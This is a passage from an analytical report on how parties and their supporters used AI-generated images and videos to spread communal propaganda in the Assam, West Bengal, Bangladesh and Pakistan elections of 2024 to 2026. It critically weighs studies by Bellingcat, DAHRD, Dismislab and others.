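On 7 February 2026 the same account posted an 18-second clip captioned "Point blank shot", in which Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, seems to shoot two Muslim men. According to Alt News' *All charades dropped*, the footage of Sarma handling an air rifle looked real but was intercut with AI-generated images of two bearded men in skullcaps as the targets. The clip also included an AI image of Sarma as a cowboy and an on-screen demand for an "infiltrator-free Assam".

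One of the two men was Gogoi, according to Bellingcat's *How India’s Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*. Gogoi, a Hindu, has worn Muslim dress at Eid and similar occasions, but the picture of him in a singlet and skullcap did not come from any of them. That part of the clip is a deepfake, though its makers were not trying to convince anyone that Sarma had shot Gogoi. The clip is disturbing because Sarma, the man with the gun, is real and runs the state's government.

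The video had more than a million views when it disappeared. Alt News could not tell at first whether X or the party had removed it, but the state BJP chief, Dilip Saikia, later said "we got the video deleted", according to Northeast Now.

The party's explanations changed over the following weeks. On 9 February Sarma told reporters he knew nothing about any video. A local BJP leader, Ranjib Kumar Sarma, said "There is no comment. It has been deleted", according to Al Jazeera's *AI video of Assam CM Sarma shooting Muslims causes outrage in India*. The party then called the post "unauthorised" and removed one of the four co-convenors of its social media cell, Scroll reported. Saikia said the party had not meant to target Muslims, that volunteers made its content and that co-convenors could post only routine material without approval.

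A month later the chief minister defended the clip. Alt News' *Himanta defends shooting video* describes a 12 March interview in which Sarma called it "fine" except that it should have said the men were "Bangladeshis". Sarma said the party had deleted it because the omission made it "constitutionally and legally wrong", and that it would go up again with a correction. On 15 March Sarma told the television channel NDTV that "one has to aim and hit the Bangladeshis. Point blank", and then suggested rubber bullets. In the same interview Sarma denied having any problem with Muslims as a whole, and mentioned having employed a Muslim driver for 30 years.

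Sarma's approval makes it hard to treat the clip as one immature volunteer's mistake, although the post may still have been unauthorised, since he could approve of it afterwards without having ordered it. The proposed correction is also odd, because according to Alt News the original text already promised "no mercy" for Bangladeshis.

In the 12 March interview, while defending an earlier call to underpay "Miya" rickshaw drivers, Sarma said that any Assamese person could tell a Bangladeshi from an Assamese. Bangladeshis "might be able to show documentation, but that is not enough", he said, because activists could have helped forge it. If papers can't prove that a Bengali-speaking Muslim is Indian, Sarma's distinction between Bangladeshis and Muslim citizens would not protect those citizens from the threat in the video.

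### Bellingcat's count

Two notorious videos are not enough to judge the rest of a party's output, so Bellingcat collected the photos and videos that the BJP's official accounts in Assam and West Bengal posted on Facebook, Instagram and X in December 2025, four months before voting. It did the same for the BJP's main opponent in each state. It counted items posted on several platforms only once and excluded posts with no overt political message, such as holiday greetings.

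Bellingcat judged that 194 of the BJP's 499 posts met the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers discrimination based on characteristics such as religion and national origin. Thirty-one of those posts contained obvious AI imagery.

| Party account | Posts examined | Posts with obvious AI | AI posts judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 24 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 7 |
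| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 0 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 0 |

The BJP's AI posts were about twice as likely to be hateful as its other posts, at 74% (31 of 42) compared with 36% (163 of 457).

AI posts were more hateful than other posts in at least one of the two states, though combining the two BJP accounts may exaggerate this gap. The Assam branch used AI in 14% of its posts, against 5% in West Bengal, and it may also have been more hateful in general. If the Assam branch's AI posts were no more hateful than its other posts, it would have posted about 149 of the two accounts' 163 hateful items made without AI. West Bengal would then have had about 14 hateful items among its 283 posts without AI, or 5%, while half of its AI posts were hateful.

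Leaving out holiday greetings probably also widened the gap. Greetings and devotional pictures made up most of the AI images that Chauchard and Garimella found on WhatsApp. If the BJP posted many AI greetings too, counting them would lower the hateful share of its AI posts.

The BJP could also object to the definition of hate speech. Because it covers national origin, a post attacking "Bangladeshis" counts as hateful even if it never mentions Islam, so Sarma's correction would not have changed Bellingcat's classification. If the party regards such posts as ordinary immigration politics, it would want them left out of the hateful count. The largest group of hateful posts, 66, called Bangladeshi or Bengali-origin Muslims "infiltrators" or "foreigners", and eight of these used obvious AI. If none of the 66 counted as hateful, AI posts would still be hateful more often than the rest, at 23 of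 42 (55%) compared with 105 of 457 (23%).

Nevertheless, 84% of the party's hateful posts showed no obvious sign of AI. Bellingcat looked for flaws such as unnaturally smooth textures and several people with the same face, so it could have missed more skilful work. But AI would account for half of the hateful posts only if Bellingcat had missed more than twice as many AI posts as it found. Most of this propaganda relied on other methods, as it had in 2024.

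AI is probably linked to hostility because a party can film its own rallies but has no footage of an imagined Muslim takeover. AI can also add emotion to a real event. In December 2025, a crowd in Bangladesh beat to death Dipu Das, a Hindu garment worker accused of insulting Islam. Days later, the Assam BJP posted a video with a picture of Das, altered with AI to show him crying, and the words "Save Hindus". Das and the killing were real, and the added tears were not a factual claim that viewers were likely to check.

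Joyojeet Pal, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Bellingcat that politicians had stopped caring whether such images looked real. It mattered to voters whether they already believed the story, and AI could quickly supply more versions of it. Ritwick Shrivastav, the consultant who made a candidate's image deliberately "cartoony" in 2024, had reached the same view.

### What the parties said about their own use of AI

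Rupam Goswami, a spokesperson for the Assam BJP, did not directly answer Bellingcat's questions about the party's general use of AI, but he denied that it had posted AI-generated photos of Gogoi, saying "BJP does not stoop so low." The party's posts contradict this. Bellingcat published a photograph that Gogoi had shared in June 2025 beside the Assam BJP's version, which had been edited with AI to add a skullcap, a beard and a Quran. The Quint's *Assam Polls See Spike in AI Hate Content* describes two more videos from the same branch. In one, posted on 7 January 2026, Gogoi wears a lungi and a Muslim prayer cap as he meets Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. In the other, he recites Pakistan's national anthem. Neither the BJP's West Bengal branch nor the Trinamool Congress replied to Bellingcat.

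Congress was the heaviest user of AI in Bellingcat's data, with AI in 21% of its Assam posts, compared with 8% for the two BJP branches together. Aman Wadud, a Congress spokesperson, said the AI was obvious in some of the party's videos and that the party did not intend to mislead anyone. "We don't violate people's dignity, we don't falsely accuse people," Wadud said.

Bellingcat's results support the first half of that statement, at least for religious and ethnic hatred. They don't test the second half, because Bellingcat counted hateful posts, not false ones. Analysts and observers cited in The Sentinel's *AI-Driven Disinformation Enters Assam's Election Battlefield for the First Time* accused both parties of using AI to create fake images and false narratives. Still, Congress's record is good evidence that a party can use AI heavily in a campaign without attacking a religious community.

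### Was the Assam campaign "industrialised"?

The strongest claims about Assam come from the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), an advocacy group in the Netherlands. In a 72-page report published two days before the state voted on 9 April 2026, DAHRD called the campaign the "first industrialised AI disinformation operation in an Indian state election", according to The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026).

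DAHRD monitored 273 accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026 and examined 2,462 posts. Using a checklist of 13 signs, it classed 432 Facebook and Instagram posts, which had 45.4 million views, as "likely" or "very likely" AI-generated. Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure in the 2026 Assam election* (2026) described them as "432 confirmed AI-generated posts", which overstates DAHRD's finding.

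One Instagram account, Politooons, drew 40.2 million of the views (88%) with 102 posts, an average of about 394,000 per post. The campaign's other 330 AI posts drew 5.2 million views in total, or about 16,000 each.

BOOM (2026) reports that Politooons published polished AI reels in Assamese and Hindi with themes that matched the BJP's, including infiltration and Sarma as a strong leader. DAHRD considers the account a coordinated operation rather than an individual creator. The number of reels doesn't settle this, because one person with current tools could make 102 in about five months, or roughly two every three days. For *Cheap, Fast, Cinematic*, a BOOM investigation, Chowdhury (2025) got Google's Veo 3 video generator to produce three inflammatory clips about Muslims within minutes.

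DAHRD describes a "six-tier" system in which material passed from leaders' pages through party pages, friendly media and local networks to WhatsApp groups, with accounts that mass-produced AI content at the bottom. Its main evidence for coordination is that the same videos appeared on several accounts within hours. A central team could produce that pattern, but so could supporters who follow one another and repost popular videos. Proving central control would require evidence of payments, shared administrators or instructions.

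Local journalists at Pratidin Media Network, which runs the newspaper Asomiya Pratidin, had reported claims that the BJP created thousands of fake accounts, which would strengthen DAHRD's case if true. Attackers vandalised the newspaper's office less than a day after voting ended, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Office of Indian newspaper attacked after alleged threat by Assam chief minister* (2026). The attack shows that reporting on the subject was risky, but it doesn't confirm the claims.

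The Quint attributes another, much smaller count to DAHRD: 158 AI posts among 8,635 over three months, with nearly 1.4 million views. AI made up 1.8% of posts in this count and 17.5% in the other, which recorded more than 30 times as many views. Both counts include 31 AI items about Gogoi, so they probably overlap. The smaller count must leave out most of Politooons's audience, which alone was nearly 30 times that count's total views.

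It is also unclear which count DAHRD's monthly figures come from. The Federal gives 70 AI posts in January, 58 in February and 18 in March, and cites these as evidence that most of the campaign ran before the Model Code of Conduct took effect on 15 March. If these 146 posts belong to the larger count, the other 286 must date from November, December and the first days of April. But 146 is close to the 158 in the smaller count, so the monthly figures may come from that one.

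The reported numbers of likes also conflict, and until they are reconciled, they are not a reliable measure of how viewers responded. The Federal and BOOM both report more than 100,000 likes for all 432 posts, but BOOM also reports 4.57 million for Politooons alone. The lower figure would mean about one like for every 450 views, and the higher about one for every nine. The figures may cover different sets of posts, or one may be an error.

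DAHRD's estimate of reach is the weakest part of its case. According to The Observer Post's *Industrial-Scale AI Disinformation Targets Assam Muslims Ahead of Polls, DAHRD Warns* (2026), DAHRD added up the followers of all 273 accounts to get 407 million, and reasoned that at 1% engagement a single AI post could reach four million people, or a sixth of Assam's voters. This counts someone ten times if they follow ten of the accounts, and assumes that every account shares the same post. By DAHRD's own figures, the average AI post got about 105,000 views. Many of those viewers probably lived outside Assam, since some of the material was in Hindi.

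The report also describes a "propaganda-to-policy pipeline", in which AI posts about "land jihad", the claim that Muslims are taking over land, led to a February 2026 law restricting property sales. The posts came before the law, but that doesn't prove they led to it. The BJP controlled both the state government and some of the accounts, so it could have planned the law and the posts together, or passed the law regardless of the posts.

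DAHRD's argument about language is better supported. Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports DAHRD's argument that Sarma switched from "Miya" to "Bangladeshi" for legal reasons while still targeting the same people. Sarma's explanation of what was wrong with the shooting video directly supports this. DAHRD's findings about Gogoi are also important because some of the fakes came from official BJP accounts and a cabinet minister's verified account. DAHRD found six more fabricated videos about Gogoi's wife, Elizabeth Colburn, who holds no public office, and some of them placed her in intimate scenes.

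"Industrialised" is therefore too strong a word for what DAHRD documented. It counted a few hundred AI posts over five months, and one account with an unknown owner drew most of their audience. DAHRD also found that the governing party openly posted deepfakes of its main opponent, which is more serious than the total number of views and doesn't depend on it.

### West Bengal

The BJP was in opposition in West Bengal, so it used its videos there to warn of what would happen if the governing Trinamool Congress stayed in power. Alt News (2026) collected about ten of them from the BJP's official accounts.

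One video shows a deepfake of Firhad Hakim, the mayor of Kolkata, announcing "mini Pakistan" clusters across the state. It then shows crowds of Muslims crossing a barbed-wire border and mobs overrunning Kolkata. The announcement is invented, but the phrase "mini Pakistan" comes from a controversy about Hakim a decade earlier, and many voters already associated it with him.

On 10 March 2026 the party's youth wing posted a video in the style of a well-known collection of Bengali folk tales. The video casts the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, as an "Evil Queen". Under the queen's rule, men in dhotis turn into bearded men in lungis. Rice pudding becomes *sewai*, a vermicelli dish associated with Eid, and *jol*, the word Bengali Hindus use for water, becomes *pani*, the usual word among Bengali Muslims. At the end the queen flees to Bangladesh with her Muslim supporters. Although both words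 for water and the people who use them are Bengali, the video treats only the Hindu version as belonging to the state.

A video from 2 April is harder to classify because it uses AI-generated scenes to depict real riots. It shows Hindu families praying and sharing food when men in skullcaps storm the neighbourhood at night and set fire to homes. The caption refers to victims of the riots in Murshidabad, a district of West Bengal. Viewers can't tell which details come from the real violence and which the makers invented. If a fact-checker establishes that the images are synthetic, the party can still reply that Hindus did lose their homes.

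Alt News chose these videos as examples and did not count how often the party posted such material. It says AI videos drove the BJP's social media campaign in the state, but Bellingcat found obvious AI in only 5% of the West Bengal branch's posts in December. The party may have used AI more as voting approached, or the AI videos may have been its most memorable posts.

### Fabricated evidence on WhatsApp

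The official videos mostly depicted fears, and few viewers would have taken them for recordings, but a later video that circulated in northern India looked like evidence. On 10 November 2025, a car explosion in Delhi killed 15 people. Within hours, according to Chowdhury, WhatsApp groups were sharing a clip of Muslim men in skullcaps and lab coats working with chemicals, while a voice warned that they were preparing the poison ricin to contaminate vegetable markets and kill Hindus.

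The men and the laboratory in the video were AI-generated. The story had a basis in news from a few days earlier, when police in the state of Gujarat reported foiling a ricin plot. Police had released few details, and the video added invented ones. The men wore religious clothing, which turned an accusation against particular suspects into one against Muslims in general. A pro-BJP Facebook page called Phir Ek Baar Modi Sarkar posted a similar clip, and another about a plan to poison food offerings at temples.

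This video is closer to what people had feared before the 2024 election than anything the BJP's state branches posted. It was realistic, appeared when people were frightened and short of information, and accused a community of planning mass murder. It carried no watermark or name, and its maker is unknown. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that politicians benefit from extreme propaganda "without official fingerprints". That gives parties a motive to leave such material to anonymous accounts, but it doesn't show that a party made this video. Meanwhile, the BJP's Delhi branch posted a reel under its own name that compared Muslims to mosquitoes to be removed from the electoral rolls.

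## How was AI used around religion in Bangladesh's elections?

The most distinctive AI videos in Bangladesh portrayed the Hindu minority as a source of votes, whereas AI videos in Assam portrayed the religious minority there as a threat. Before Bangladesh's February 2026 election, AI videos showed Hindu women telling street interviewers that they were backing Jamaat-e-Islami, the country's main Islamist party. Meanwhile, accounts in India shared AI videos of Bangladeshi Hindus begging for rescue. Hindus did face real violence in these months, but people disagree about how much of it was religious.

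### From scattered fakes to daily videos

AI played little part in the January 2024 election. Toma (2025), in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, mentions only a few incidents, such as deepfakes in which candidates seemed to withdraw. Edited photographs, misleading videos and false text were much more common.

This changed after May 2025, when Google released Veo 3, a model that turns a written prompt into video with speech. Earlier AI videos were recognizable by their warped faces and awkward voices, flaws that Veo 3 largely removed. Its clips lasted eight seconds, so campaigners joined several together, and a cut every eight seconds became one of the few visible signs that a video was AI-generated.

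From 18 to 28 June 2025, Toma, a researcher at the Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation Dismislab, recorded every AI-generated campaign video that appeared in their own Facebook feed. After removing duplicates, Toma had 70 videos with more than 23 million views and a million reactions in total. The average was about 328,000 views, but one clip had 3.5 million, so a typical video had fewer. A personal feed is a poor sample, because Facebook tends to show people more of what they already watch. The videos reached a large audience, but this sample can't show what share of political content they made up.

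Dismislab's second study, *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, covered the weeks before the official campaign. Abrar and Islam identified 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, and collected everything they posted from 1 to 15 January 2026. They also checked the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They found 576 AI videos on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok, most of them without an AI label. Some videos were counted more than once because they were uploaded to several platforms. The Facebook pages and profiles averaged nearly two AI videos a day each.

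This was a purposive sample, and counts depend heavily on where researchers look. The EU Election Observation Mission tracked about 900 Facebook pages and nearly 300 TikTok accounts and identified 173 AI-generated videos, of which more than half promoted Jamaat and a fifth promoted the BNP. Dismislab found over three times as many videos on 21 pages in about two weeks, so the EU mission's total must be far from complete.

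Bubun and Ayon (2026), journalists at the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, monitored a broader list of 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups that they considered likely to spread disinformation or hate. In *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, they report recording 97 AI items between 14 December and 14 January, which came from 19 of the 615. They warn that they did not catch everything, but apparently few accounts used AI, even among those with a reason to use it.

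The 97 items drew 1.6 million likes, comments and shares within a day of posting, and about 64% of these went to 14 videos from one pro-Jamaat page, Uttorbongo Television. Its most viewed clip showed a fruit seller criticising the BNP and had more than 8 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*. The clip had nothing to do with religion. Pro-Jamaat accounts posted 50 of the 97 items. Most of their videos presented invented supporters from many social groups, including supposed Hindus, and 27 of the items attacked the BNP, mainly over extortion and corruption. None of these studies counted the videos that featured Hindu characters.

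### The synthetic Hindu voter

In one of the June 2025 clips, an interviewer stops a woman on her way home from the market and asks who she will vote for. She says Jamaat. Nobody in the clip mentions her religion, but she wears vermilion in the parting of her hair, as married Hindu women do. Other clips add *shakha-pola*, the bangles that Bengali Hindu women traditionally wear. These markers let viewers identify her community within seconds, much as skullcaps did in the Assam BJP's videos.

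By January 2026, some characters stated the message outright. In one video that Abrar and Islam describe, a woman who identifies herself as Hindu claims that her community will back Jamaat more than anyone else. She expects a Jamaat government to make them safer, and calls the leaders of "the other party" thugs and extortionists. Another woman, wearing vermilion and bangles, tells viewers to take a broom to anyone from the BNP who comes offering a "Family Card", a benefit the party had promised.

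A Hindu endorsement was valuable to Jamaat because it was unexpected. Bangladeshis have long seen Hindus as firm supporters of the Awami League and loyal to India, according to the South Asian Policy Initiative's *Minority Report Bangladesh February 2025* (2025). Jamaat opposed Bangladesh's independence in 1971 and stands for conservative Islamic politics. With the Awami League excluded from the election, its usual voters had to choose another party or stay at home. Toma thinks the clips' makers wanted to present Jamaat as acceptable to every part of society. If so, the clips were probably meant for moderate Muslims as much as Hindus, since both might worry about how an Islamist government would treat minorities.

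Both Dismislab and The Daily Star concluded from the comments that many viewers took synthetic voters for real people. One clip of a supposed Hindu had 2,700 comments, including "Alhamdulillah Bhalo", roughly "Praise God, good". That comment could equally have come from someone who knew the video was artificial and liked its message. Bubun and Ayon also suspected that bots wrote many of the favourable comments, and one user had written "AI Video".

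Comments that address the character directly are better evidence that viewers thought the character was real. In one video, a rural woman who was not presented as Hindu praised Jamaat, and a viewer called her "little sister" and wished her well. That viewer evidently thought she was real, but nobody has measured how many people did.

Jamaat had some real Hindu support. It nominated Krishna Nandi, who led a local Jamaat committee for Hindus, in the Khulna-1 constituency, according to Raso's *The Election, as told through praise and smear*. The EU observers report that the only two Hindus elected belonged to the BNP, so Nandi did not win. His nomination still made the synthetic voters harder to rebut, because a fact-checker can prove that the woman with the shopping does not exist, but not that women like her don't vote for Jamaat.

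Supporters of the Awami League also invented Hindu opinion, but to portray Hindus as loyal to the party rather than as switching to Jamaat. Raso describes a fake news graphic claiming that 57,000 Hindu voters would not vote unless the Awami League could stand. A video altered with AI made the same claim about 100,000 Hindus in Jhenaidah district.

### Jamaat's account of who made them

Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, Jamaat's head of publicity, told Toma that the videos were "not part of any organised campaign" and that "local media cells and supporters" were behind them. A watermark led Toma to a Facebook page called Jamaat Shibir Supporters (Shibir is the party's student wing). The page's creators confirmed they had used Veo 3 and said nobody in the party had directed them.

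Toma found no official party page that had endorsed the videos, and none of the accounts in The Daily Star's investigation was an official party account. But Zubair's denial does not rule out party involvement, because a "local media cell" may well be part of the party's organisation. Accounts tied to senior figures also shared the clips. Several appeared on the page of Ishaq Khondoker, a member of the party's central council who was expected to stand for parliament. Most likely, supporters started the campaign and some party figures helped spread it. Zubair added that Jamaat planned to use AI officially later.

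The makers had mixed motives. An administrator who ran three of the 21 pages in Dismislab's second study wanted to see an Islamic party in power. The administrator denied any direct financial motive but said the pages earned money. Uttorbongo Television told The Daily Star that it had no political ties and aimed to present the "truth".

### Rival claims to Islam

BNP supporters responded with their own AI videos within days of the first Jamaat clips. Many of these accused Jamaat of exploiting Islam or departing from it. In one video from June 2025, a character says that politics in the name of Islam is different from politics for Islam, and warns against "merchants of religion".

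By winter, the BNP's supporters were using AI preachers. Of the 30 pro-BNP items that Bubun and Ayon collected, 24 attacked Jamaat. In a 16-second reel, a man dressed as an Islamic preacher accuses Jamaat of straying from the Islam practised in Madinah, the city where Muhammad founded the first Muslim community. Another AI character argues that the BNP is the true pro-Islamic party because it had nominated four people from Jamiat Ulama-e-Islam, a smaller Islamic party.

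Jamaat's supporters made similar appeals with AI-generated police officers, one of whom urged viewers, "Let your vote be in favour of Islam". Supporters of Islami Andolan Bangladesh, a rival Islamic party, produced a character who said that after 52 years of other systems it was time for Islamic government. A synthetic preacher may be more persuasive to devout viewers than a synthetic shopper, because the preacher claims the authority to tell Muslims what their religion requires rather than just giving an opinion, but nobody has tested this.

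Other videos presented Jamaat as disloyal. In one, a character says that the party failed to turn Bangladesh into Pakistan in 1971 and now wants to turn it into Afghanistan. Somebody also used AI to replace the Bangladeshi flag in a Jamaat candidate's hand with a Pakistani one. The Assam BJP had similarly used Pakistan to present Gaurav Gogoi as disloyal.

Jamaat's opponents also accused it of secret links with India. An AI-generated image showed Krishna Nandi, a Hindu candidate for Jamaat, at a fictitious meeting in Delhi with Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026). Jamaat could point to Nandi's candidacy as proof of its tolerance, but opponents could use it against the party because of the old suspicion that Hindus are loyal to India.

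Global Voices reports a study of 72 fact-checked cases of AI manipulation, of which 47 targeted the BNP and 13 targeted Jamaat, an Islamist party. Most of Jamaat's critics and supporters are Muslim, so attacking the party is not the same as attacking Muslims, and few of these videos were communal in the way the Assam ones were.

The clearest communal hatred that the EU observers found in the campaign was in more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters", which covered nearly every district and shared identical posts. The posts portrayed Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators and called for "retaliation" to protect Muslim women. This is India's "love jihad" accusation with the religions reversed. Of 170 posts that the observers collected by hand, 163 targeted Hindus. The observers do not describe any of this material as AI-generated.

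### Invented warnings

Activate Rights, a non-profit organisation, studied online campaigning from 11 December 2025 to 16 February 2026 and found AI-generated minority characters who said that they were in danger, or that people who did not vote for Jamaat would "be sent to India", according to Lokmat Times' *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026). Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a similar video, in which a Hindu woman says that Hindus have been told to vote for Jamaat or face exile. Malay Mail published AFP's report as *Coordinated Indian AI disinformation, including ‘Hindu genocide’ claims, threatens Bangladesh elections* (2026).

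It is impossible to tell whom these clips were meant to help without knowing who made them. AFP describes the woman as making an allegation, which would damage Jamaat by presenting it as a threat to minorities. Activate Rights describes invented minority voices urging people to vote for particular parties to avoid threats, which would help Jamaat by frightening Hindus into supporting it. The same video could have both effects on different viewers.

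Either way, a Hindu who believed the clip would think that staying in Bangladesh depended on how they voted. The threat implies that Hindus belong in India, just as calling Bengali-speaking Muslims in Assam "infiltrators" implies that they belong in Bangladesh.

Activate Rights also found blasphemy accusations based on video clips of politicians that had been cut to remove context. The clips were cheapfakes, but a killing in the second week of the study period showed that such accusations are dangerous however they are produced.

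### The dispute over violence against Hindus

The Assam BJP's "Save Hindus" video used the killing of Dipu Chandra Das, a 27-year-old Hindu man in Mymensingh district. On 18 December 2025, a mob beat him to death over an accusation of blasphemy, tied his body to a tree and set it on fire. Police and the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, later said they had found no evidence of blasphemy, according to Factly's *This video of a Bangladeshi Hindu man seeking protection is AI-generated*. Police arrested several suspects.

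Bangladeshi authorities and their critics disagree about how typical the killing was. In January 2026, police reported 645 incidents involving members of minorities during 2025 and classed only 12% of them as sectarian. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites rights groups that reported at least 51 incidents of violence against Hindus, including 10 killings. India's foreign ministry describes a "disturbing pattern of recurring attacks on minorities" by extremists.

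The police figure of 12% of 645 incidents is still about 77 sectarian incidents, or roughly three every two weeks. The rights groups' figure is lower, so the disagreement is mainly about the other 568 incidents. Some of these must be ordinary crimes whose victims happened to be from a minority. Others are harder to classify. If people assume that Hindus support the Awami League, an attacker can choose a Hindu neighbour's house for both political and religious reasons, and a police form that allows only one motive will leave out the other. The 12% is therefore better read as a minimum.

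Minorities went into the election with "great anxiety", according to the EU observers. Many expected a repeat of the attacks on people and places of worship that had followed the 2024 uprising, but the observers report that this did not happen. These figures show that minorities had good reason to be afraid, but they don't show anything resembling a genocide.

### "Hindu genocide" and the AI pleas for help

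The Center for the Study of Organized Hate tracked more than 700,000 posts on X that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026. The posts came from more than 170,000 accounts, and over 90% of the content originated in India. The Center did not say how many of the posts used AI, so its count can't be used to measure AI propaganda.

A photo caption in Malay Mail wrongly applies the 90% figure to all disinformation about Bangladesh, although the Center applied it only to the posts about genocide. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) likewise says that most foreign content around the election came from India, but it relies on media reports and so adds no independent evidence.

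Raqib Naik, who heads the Center, calls the posts "coordinated Indian disinformation". The accounts averaged about four posts each over 18 months, which a popular hashtag could also produce, so the totals don't establish coordination. AFP reports no evidence that India's government organised the posts.

Much of the early material needed no AI. *From ‘Hindu Persecution’ to ‘Muslim Eradication’* (2026), by the Bangladeshi fact-checkers at Rumor Scanner, examined 50 X accounts that gave a communal slant to events between 5 and 13 August 2024, just after Sheikh Hasina fell from power. About 80% of the cases used video. Nearly 30% of those videos were old, and the rest showed real incidents that the accounts misrepresented as religious persecution. Other claims of genocide or expulsion used equally simple methods. Full Fact's *Clip shows Halloween display at theme park in China, not ‘Hindu Genocide’*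 traced the video behind one claim to a theme park, and Abrar found that Indian news channels had aired a speech cut to sound like an ultimatum to Hindus.

AI-generated pleas for help became prominent after Dipu Das's death. In one 15-second video, a man films himself at night in front of a burning building and says that "they will finish us off" as they did Das. Kumar (2025) points out in *AI Video Peddled As Man Appealing To Save Hindus In Bangladesh* that the man speaks Hindi, although most Bangladeshis, including Hindus, speak Bengali. The video was therefore much better suited to viewers in India than to anyone in Mymensingh.

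Alt News traced the video to an Instagram user who posted it on 24 December, six days after the killing. According to Munmun, who checked the video for Dismislab, the same account had a clip of the user apparently filming the sinking of the Titanic, and one caption mentioned OpenAI's video model Sora. Anyone who visited the account could have seen that it posted AI clips, but that context was lost when X accounts with a record of communal posts shared the video as a genuine appeal. One of those accounts, The Jaipur Dialogues, belongs to a retired Indian civil servant.

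A second video shows a crying woman addressing her "Indian brothers". She says that a man has proposed marriage and promised her everything, and that she is frightened and confused. The Bengali caption of a Facebook reel on 30 December turned this into a demand for India to "teach Bangladesh a harsh lesson". The reel had more than 74,000 views, according to Clarion India's *Video of Bangladeshi Hindu Appealing for India’s Help is AI-generated*, and one commenter wrote that India needed to intervene. The Quint's *Fact-Check* covers a third AI clip, of a sobbing girl.

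These AI videos can show one sympathetic person who speaks the viewer's language and mentions last week's murder. Such material is hard to find in recycled riot footage, which shows crowds, usually from a distance. Cheapfakes also continued to circulate. A supposed "last video" of Das pleading with police went viral, and The Week's *Is the viral video showing police ‘handing over’ Dipu Chandra Das* (2025) reports that fact-checkers debunked it.

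### Claims that crossed the border both ways

Invented Bangladeshis were also used in Indian politics. In December 2025, four months before West Bengal voted, users shared a 14-second video of a Muslim man who says he comes from "superpower Bangladesh", lives in Kolkata and supports the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee. He adds that Bangladeshis will soon rule West Bengal. *Video Showing A Bangladeshi Man Saying They Will ‘Rule West Bengal’* (Das, 2025) found that the video was AI-generated. The video uses the man's endorsement to discredit Banerjee, as the "Miyaland" voter's endorsement was used against a politician in Assam.

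After the BJP won West Bengal in May 2026, most of the cross-border false claims that Rumor Scanner recorded were about India rather than Bangladesh. Bangladeshi profiles helped spread at least 28 false claims about violence after the Indian state elections, including one that Hindu extremists had killed 487 Muslims in 72 hours. News reports said at least 13 people had died, only one of them Muslim. In August 2024, an Indian account had made the equally baseless claim that militants had killed 10,000 Hindus in Bangladesh.

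AI was a small part of this exchange too. Thirteen of the 28 claims used material from unrelated past events, five used foreign footage, two used footage from Bangladesh and at least five used staged scenes. If those categories don't overlap, at most three claims could have relied on AI. *How a deleted Facebook video resurfaced to stoke cross-border religious hate* (Islam, 2026) does mention AI-generated images among the false claims about attacks on Muslims.

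The most menacing video in Islam's investigation was real footage of a Bangladeshi content creator threatening to attack and forcibly convert Hindus in Bangladesh if anyone persecuted Muslims in India. Facebook removed the original in April, but a reaction video containing parts of it, posted by an account in West Bengal, was shared more than 29,000 times. In May, nine Bangladeshi accounts reposted the threat approvingly with identical captions. A page called Hindus News posted it as a warning and drew a far larger response than the account that started the approving posts, so people who condemned the threat helped spread it to those it was meant to frighten.

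A case from November 2026 combined these problems. Two local BNP leaders in Narail district died after an attack on a party procession. Two days later, in apparent revenge, people looted and burned houses in the village of Bendarchar. Reporters there counted 60 to 70 damaged houses, mostly linked to the Awami League, and found that no Hindus lived in the village. The only Hindu-owned house known to have been attacked was elsewhere and belonged to a local Awami League leader.

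Posts online described political attacks in Narail as the burning of 200 Hindu homes. *How political attacks in Narail portrayed as widespread communal violence* (Abrar and Islam, 2026) examined 1,130 misinformation posts from 981 accounts and found that 681 of them claimed attacks on minorities. Awami League supporters posted the first claims. Accounts in India contributed 14% of the posts but drew 42% of the interactions on Facebook and 56% of the views on YouTube.

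Police said that the reports of attacks on Hindu homes in Bendarchar were fabricated and that the videos were old and AI-made, according to Ekushey TV's *নড়াইলে হিন্দুদের বাড়িঘরে হামলার ভিডিও পুরোনো, এআই দিয়ে তৈরি* (2026). The field reporting supports the claim that the reports were fabricated. The blanket reference to AI is riskier, because dozens of houses in the village had burned and it gives people a reason to disbelieve genuine footage of the fires. An expert quoted by Abrar and Islam feared that the exaggerated posts could similarly lead people to dismiss true reports of violence against minorities.

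## Did AI fakes target religious communities in Pakistan's 2024 election?

No AI fake is known to have targeted a religious community in Pakistan's election of 8 February 2024. The AI fakes that fact-checkers found were about a boycott of the vote, while the religious smears used edited or mislabelled footage, or plain text. Pakistani campaigners may not have used AI as the Assam BJP did, but few people were monitoring them closely enough to be sure.

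### Imran Khan's voice clone

Imran Khan had been in jail since August 2023, and the authorities did not allow his party, PTI, to hold public rallies. Late on 17 December, the party played a speech in Khan's synthetic voice at an online rally, over an AI-generated image of him that seemed to speak. The speech drew more than 1.4 million views on YouTube, according to Reuters' *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes*.

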